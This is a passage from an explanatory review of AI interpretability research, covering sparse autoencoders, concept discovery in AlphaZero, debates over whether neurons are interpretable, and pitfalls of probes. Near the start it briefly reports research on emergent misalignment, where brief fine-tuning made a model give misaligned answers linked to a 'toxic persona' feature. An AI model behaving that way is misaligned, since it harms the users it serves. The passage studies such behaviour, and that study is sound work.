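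There is substantial evidence for this weakness. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes on SAE features did no better than probes on the original activations. Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction loses information, so a probe cannot get anything from it that the activations lack. Also in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts. Simple baselines detected the concepts better than an SAE, and prompting or fine-tuning worked better than steering with an SAE feature for making a model write about a concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research.

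In discovery, a researcher needs a list of possibilities short enough to check, and an unreliable feature does less harm because a later experiment can rule it out. In the main quantitative example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected features that predicted how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly. However, the same five people wrote that study and the position paper, and the rhyme planning and emergent misalignment examples include no similar comparison.

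According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and found that this direction could also cause and suppress misalignment, without an SAE. The result might favour simpler methods in this case, which fits Peng and colleagues' argument because the researchers already knew which answers were misaligned. However, the SAE split the change into parts, such as malicious characters and sarcasm, which a single average would combine. Wang and colleagues also report that they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods.

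The two uses are less distinct than the argument suggests. Steering with the toxic persona feature means acting on a concept, and it worked well once the search had found the right feature. Some researchers think poor feature selection explains much of the SAEs' weakness at steering. The toxic persona feature was also unknown only in the sense that nobody had predicted it. The misbehaviour was already known, easy to detect and the result of a brief fine-tuning run.

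Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in ordinary language, which limits what researchers can discover this way. If the model uses a feature that readers can't make sense of, they will probably mistake it for one of the many irrelevant entries or for an artefact of the SAE.

A newer method automates part of the naming. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system trained to turn an activation directly into text. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a couplet, and the text shows the model planning to end it with "rabbit". Researchers can see this without labeling a list of features, but the explanation is still limited to words people already have.

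## Chess concepts outside human play

The features in the previous section had familiar names once researchers had found them. Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it far better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is especially suitable because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations.

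### Probing for concepts on a list

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose code contains formulas for ideas such as material (the total value of a side's pieces) and king safety. The researchers wrote 116 more themselves. They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

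A network can learn human concepts without human examples. Many of the concepts became readable to probes after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probes on the raw board or the untrained network did much worse, so training made the difference. A formula fitted to the network's evaluations also gave the pieces roughly their textbook values.

These probes, like any others, could find only the concepts on the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no such list. It rebuilds activations by adding together a small set of learned patterns. They could interpret some of these patterns but left most of those in later layers unexplained.

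McGrath and colleagues also found signs that their list was incomplete. Most probe scores stopped rising at about layer 10 of 20, so they concluded that the list covered only the earlier layers. In all 12 cases where one probe rated White's position far higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. They suggest that the network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish's formula doesn't need to do because Stockfish's search handles exchanges separately.

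A human concept that becomes harder to read in deeper layers is a weaker hint that a network uses different concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network and could read human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations", but a network may also discard information it no longer needs. In AlphaZero, a Stockfish concept called "imbalance" was readable in early layers but not in the last shared layer, and it had almost no influence on the evaluation.

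Researchers still use fixed lists of chess concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172, all computed from the current board, so none of them can describe a plan that takes several moves.

### A vector that separates good plans from bad ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans without starting from a list. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart in playing strength, preferred different moves. Whatever distinguishes the two versions must have developed late in training.

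For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that gives the chosen line a higher score at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the chosen and rejected lines. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they wanted the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. (A vector of all zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a useful solution also needs a minimum gap between the scores.) For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

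Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (4, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score, 4 against 1, but so does (0, 0, −1), with −2 against −3. If the activations one step later are (5, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 2), only the first vector still scores the chosen line higher. Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with lines that branch off from it at later moves.

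The layers Schut and colleagues studied have 16,384 neurons, so some vector will nearly always separate a small number of lines. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a concept. Stronger evidence has to come from other positions where the same vector also separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions *prototypes*.

### Teaching the concept to a weaker network

The first filter keeps a candidate only if another network can learn it from prototypes:

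1. Take the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
2. Train this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
3. Test how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.
4. Compare the result with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples Schut and colleagues present, students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions. But the prototype-trained students also improved more on the random positions, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being more instructive in general, rather than from the concept they share.

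### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

A teachable concept might still be one that people already know. To look for signs of unfamiliar concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the *rank* of each set of activations, which is the number of dimensions it spans (the number of nonzero singular values).

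| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, the representations of positions from its own games span 412 more dimensions than those of positions from human games. The two sets of positions have almost the same rank as inputs, which is evidence against the difference coming from more varied positions in AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

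Rank counts dimensions, not concepts, so the difference doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 extra concepts. It also doesn't show that the space of human games lies inside the space of AlphaZero's games, because each could include dimensions that the other lacks. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so those from human games show how AlphaZero represents the positions people reach, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it.

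The second filter applies the same comparison to each candidate. Schut and colleagues ordered the directions in each set of activations by their singular values. They then rebuilt the candidate vector twice, once from the first k human directions and once from the first k AlphaZero directions. The *novelty score* is the error of the human reconstruction minus the error of the AlphaZero reconstruction. A candidate passes if its score is positive for every k they tried.

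For example, suppose that activations have three coordinates. Human games vary most along the first coordinate, then the second, then the third. AlphaZero's games vary most along the third, then the first, then the second. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the coordinates left out:

| Candidate | k | Error, human directions | Error, AlphaZero's directions | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
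| (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 1 = 10 | −5 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first candidate passes and the second fails. When all three directions are used, every error is zero, because human games also vary along the third coordinate. So a candidate can pass even if it lies entirely within the space of human games, as long as it depends on directions that are less prominent there.

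The novelty filter removed only 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability test. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so it isn't surprising that AlphaZero's directions usually described them better. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each one different concepts. The players first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

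| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match the counts. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give at least 0.32 if each concept is treated as one observation. The average gain could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, but four players are too few to say how other experts would do.

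The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. The student networks had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players might have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, which would help them with any of its puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this strong already look for moves that aren't obvious. A second group of grandmasters trained on random AlphaZero positions would have tested this possibility.

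Other evidence suggests that people learn from a program's moves in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after programs surpassed them. Those players improved without examples chosen using concept vectors. The grandmasters' improvement is therefore good evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts.

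### New concepts or new combinations

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, and retreated to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn still on h7.

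Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, but the grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined in a position that didn't seem to call for either. Schut and colleagues count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their claim doesn't depend on finding an entirely new idea. They also admit it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

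The researchers tried to clarify the concept by linking its vector to those for human concepts, including controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links show which known concepts are related to the new one, but not how much of it they leave unexplained. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that existing vocabulary is roughly sufficient for any single chess position, whereas a single mathematical problem can require a new concept. For example, the short proof that dominoes can't cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners relies on the colours of the squares, which a list of possible domino placements doesn't include.

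The published examples of AlphaZero's concepts are better described as new combinations of existing concepts than as new concepts. A researcher's concept set can still fail to match AlphaZero's if it leaves out a combination. For example, a list with "weakened king" and "queen sacrifice" as separate entries doesn't show when AlphaZero uses them together.

### Other games and sciences

DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero. It uses sparse autoencoders to compare good and bad lines of play.

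In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) search for concepts in positions instead of activations. A language model proposes a short program that returns "true" or "false" for any position. They keep the program if its rate of "true" results is more than one percentage point higher in winning positions than in losing ones. If two programs overlap too much, they keep only the more useful one. The method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

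Their test is stricter than the grandmaster puzzles in one respect. It includes positions where the engine's best move has been played but a later mistake has lost the advantage. A rule such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the original examples, but it fails on these positions because the pawn is still on d6. The score is the lowest of three accuracies, measured on good positions, bad positions and these near misses. The language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when it simply proposed explanations and 29.6% with the new method.

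Many of the discovered concepts were familiar, such as having more material or two bishops. The less familiar ones often combined several ideas, as did 19 of Fable 5's 20 concepts. Fifteen titled players preferred the method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, though the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%. These concepts help explain why a move is good, but they don't show what the engine represents internally.

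In biology, *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that SAEs on protein models have recovered well-established concepts such as binding sites, but that success is "far from universal". *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) went further with a model of single cells, extracting a competitive algorithm for studying how blood cells develop. An algorithm can be useful even if nobody gains a new concept from it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) similarly distinguishes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures but hasn't yet given people new intuitions, from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which have.

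### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through examples instead of naming them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words. Calling a feature "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, while a new word reminds them that it may not. Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words to longer descriptions in ordinary words because people need short words to combine ideas easily, as in "houseboat".

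In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested how such words might work. They added a new word to the small language model Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples were requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", each followed by an answer with some property, such as being one sentence long. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, and put its description into the prompt in place of the word.

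Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The model's own descriptions closed 83%, which gives the objection some support. But a description could fail to capture the property. For answers that used the word "like" unusually often, the new word closed 103% of the gap and the description only 32%.

One of the model's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". This made little sense to the researchers, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A model's description can therefore be accurate for models and still mislead a human reader.

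The seven properties were all human concepts, so these results show that a new word can represent a concept, but not that it can reveal an unknown one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closer to showing the latter with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. Gemma learned to produce such answers, although no one had defined what they have in common.

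## The neuron for cats and cars

The chess researchers suspected that a network had concepts people lack. Researchers can also miss a familiar concept and conclude that a neuron represents none. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, now believes that he and his colleagues made this mistake with the best-known neuron in the field.

The neuron is number 55 in layer 4e, a late layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that neurons that looked mysterious at first usually had a simple explanation, except for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. This neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

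AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature and the neuron just happened to respond to both. The article also describes a test of whether the neuron represented "sleekness". If it did, images generated to activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers reportedly found only cats and cars. That is evidence against sleekness, but cats and cars might share some other property that snakes and ferrets lack.

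In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that provided a second piece of evidence. A car feature seemed to spread into neurons that detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, and thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

Suppose three dog neurons each respond to a different breed, and a car activates all three at strength 1. A later neuron could add the three values, subtract 2 and replace a negative result with zero. It would output 1 for a car and 0 for a single dog. The network could then detect cars without a car neuron in the earlier layer, but it would wrongly detect a car in any photograph containing all three breeds.

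If neurons hold arbitrary mixtures like this, studying them one at a time won't work. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. It used a sparse autoencoder to look for better units, and much of the field did the same.

### How the pictures misled

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had joined the AI interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both examples were errors. He grew suspicious because some of the incoherent neurons became clearer each time the tools improved, according to *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

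The main tool had been *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts with noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active. Researchers add constraints to keep the result looking like a natural image, and the picture depends on which constraints they choose. The picture also includes anything that raises the activation, even if it is unrelated to the neuron's main function. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur. Researchers who saw these features concluded that the neuron detected animals.

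According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the generated image activated the network along the same path as real photographs. They also looked at both *poles* of the neuron, the inputs that push its value up and those that push it down. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat pushed it up. Round faces, balls and wheels pushed it down. The team concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

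These results conflict with the earlier report that only cats and cars activate the neuron. The earlier test used generated images, so a generator biased towards animals could explain the difference.

The dog neurons had a similar problem. Dogs far outnumber cars in the training photographs, and the program kept settling on dog images. The team used AI agents to trace how signals flow through the circuit and to ablate connections. They concluded that the neurons respond to an object that faces the camera and whose left and right sides look alike, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front.

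The connections are better evidence than the pictures here, because the two explanations predict different wiring. If the car is in superposition, some later neuron should recover it from the combination, like the one that subtracts 2 in the example. Cammarata reports that there is no such neuron. He says that information about pose flows into both the car circuit and the dog circuit, as it should if both use it.

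This was the only such circuit that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata says he never saw another. Losing it weakens the case for superposition in image networks but does not refute the hypothesis. Small networks trained on artificial data do develop superposition.

### What happens when neurons run short

Cammarata also looked for superposition where it should be most likely, in a layer with very few neurons. According to Leiphone, he reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered broader concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

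The experiment shows that a shortage of neurons does not always produce superposition. But superposition works best for features that are rarely active, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so an early layer full of curve detectors is an easy test of Cammarata's account. The same shortage of neurons in a late layer, where features are rarer, would be a harder test.

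InceptionV1's late layers looked the hardest to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which made those layers hard to train. With newer designs but the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several more specific neurons.

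Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalisation*. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something nearby, and from there to something else. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In the "V shape" case, all the inputs share a property, whereas "Iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy". We can therefore understand how a neuron came to respond to its inputs even if they don't share a single concept.

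### Neurons in language models

Neurons in language models had looked even harder to interpret. By Cammarata's account, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project he started the same year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

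He warns against taking these figures as precise. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as a single concept. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In many of the cases where it seemed to respond to something unrelated, the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this connection because it used only the preceding text.

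In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Besides checking which texts activate a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output.

Suppose a neuron is active at the comma after "Denver" and makes "Colorado" more likely as the next word. A tool that based its labels only on where neurons are active could label this one a comma neuron and leave out its effect on the next word.

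For each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from strong activations. Researchers can therefore concentrate on those, and leave aside the weak activations that are hardest to describe, without losing much of what the model does.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

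- **Detection.** Using only the description, a second model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. This recovered 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored. If removal raised the loss by 10 units and 8 of those were recoverable, the simulation would recover about 5.8.
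- **Writing inputs.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation score is the most informative of the three because it requires the right values at the right tokens and measures their effect on the model. By this score, more than a quarter of the recoverable damage remains unexplained.

According to Tigges and colleagues, most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are "genuinely polysemantic". They acknowledge that this judgment can depend on what a researcher counts as one concept. One neuron that they associate with Colorado has a rare second role involving "tornado". The words have similar endings, and Colorado has tornadoes, but such connections are easy to think of after the fact, and neither has to be the reason the network uses one neuron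 for both.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also judge neurons by what they contribute. In a transformer, a neuron with activation h adds

h · w

to the model's running activations, where the vector w is the same for every input. The input can change only the size and sign of the contribution. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These look unrelated until one sees that the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automatic description of the inputs did not mention the name.

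The fixed vector w could be the sum of a "cat" vector and a "car" vector, so it does not guarantee a single concept. Shone and Dunlap therefore checked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing one fact usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron explains only a small part of how the model recalls something.

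*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods.

### How other researchers responded

The essay drew enthusiasm and criticism within days. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove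 AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives outsiders too optimistic a view of the field. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

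Potts's criticism came before the November measurements, which answer part of it. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things, just as a mechanic might recognise 90% of the parts in an engine without knowing how they work together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined how many parts there are. The study used 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. The larger models in each family of dense models, which do not divide their neurons into experts, needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

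| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone explaining one token in the largest model would have to consider 286,000 neurons.

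The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the shared expert, a group of neurons that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that group, the share of neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the *router*, which assigns tokens to experts. A neuron that receives mostly legal text will look selective for legal text whatever it computes. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this check on the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token.

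These measurements don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs could be active just as rarely as a neuron with one. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test this.

### Finding a concept or inventing one

People use their own categories to judge whether inputs are unrelated. In a discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a commenter imagines researchers who have never heard of entropy studying a neuron that detects it. They notice that the neuron responds to warmer systems and sometimes to two gases mixing, so they conclude that it must be polysemantic.

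The opposite mistake is just as easy, because any two things have something in common. Cats and cars are both found in garages, for example. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

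For the cat-and-car neuron, the alternative to "V shape" is the list "cat face or car front". The two descriptions agree on the images that made the neuron famous, so only other images can separate them:

| Image | "Cat face or car front" | "V shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Active | Active |
| Cat face with a rounded outline | Active | Inactive |
| V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active |
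| Ball | Inactive | Inactive |

The flames and fireboats that Cammarata's team reported support the description "V shape", but if those images gave the team the idea, they can't independently test it. A decisive test would fix the description first and have someone else collect new images for the two middle rows. It should also include the same cat or car with only its outline changed, so that only the outline could explain a difference in the neuron's response. *Zoom In* suggested holding claims about networks to the natural-science standard of falsifiability.

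The 95% detection score for language models shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not that the description names one concept. A description such as "cat faces or car fronts" would also distinguish a neuron's active inputs from random ones, because random inputs rarely contain either. The test would be harder if it included near misses, which for a Colorado neuron could be passages about Utah or about cities in other states.

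The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that a main reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary passages may fail in such situations, so a test for this purpose should include such situations.

Recursive generalisation needs another kind of test, because a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. Leiphone's example is a neuron whose responses extend from rapeseed flowers through yellow and round things to broccoli. A chain invented afterwards would probably not match the order in which the neuron acquired its responses. Researchers could therefore write down the chain from the finished network, then check the order in copies saved during training. If the neuron responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the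 proposed explanation would be wrong.

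## Signals produced by the tool, not the model

The whiskers and fur in pictures of InceptionV1's neurons came partly from the program that generated the pictures. Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching can also produce signals of their own. Some are *false alarms*, which suggest a concept or a mismatch that isn't there. Others give a *false all-clear*, a good score that hides a mistake.

### Probes that memorise

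A probe can tell nouns from verbs without any information about grammar by recognising individual words and memorising their usual labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a baseline in which each word gets a random tag, the same one wherever it appears. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

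They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points are therefore no evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The first layer may have scored better only because it makes words easier to recognise.

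Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore rewards memorising more than the real task does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

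The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

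### Readable but unused

A probe can pass these controls and still read something that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing the information the probe reads. They trained a linear probe, deleted its directions from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether the language model BERT had become worse at predicting words. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random directions.

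| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without them | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. The probe could read where phrases start, but deleting this information did not reduce accuracy. Deleting information about grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7.1%, but this could be a false alarm produced by the test itself, because the method had deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. The evidence that BERT uses the deleted information is most convincing for part of speech, where deleting random directions reduced accuracy much less.

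Deleting phrase information may have seemed harmless partly because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. They also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used this information.

### SAE features with gaps

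The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also produce misleading features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that activated on words starting with S. The feature did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for "short" activated instead. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has an unusual category of S words that excludes "short".

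The gap comes from the penalty on active entries. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1, and the activation for "short" is s + w. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

- With one entry for s and one for w, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
- With a single entry in the direction (s + w)/√2, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

Training favours the single entry, which leaves the "starts with S" feature switched off. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

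In the real SAE, the "short" feature was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

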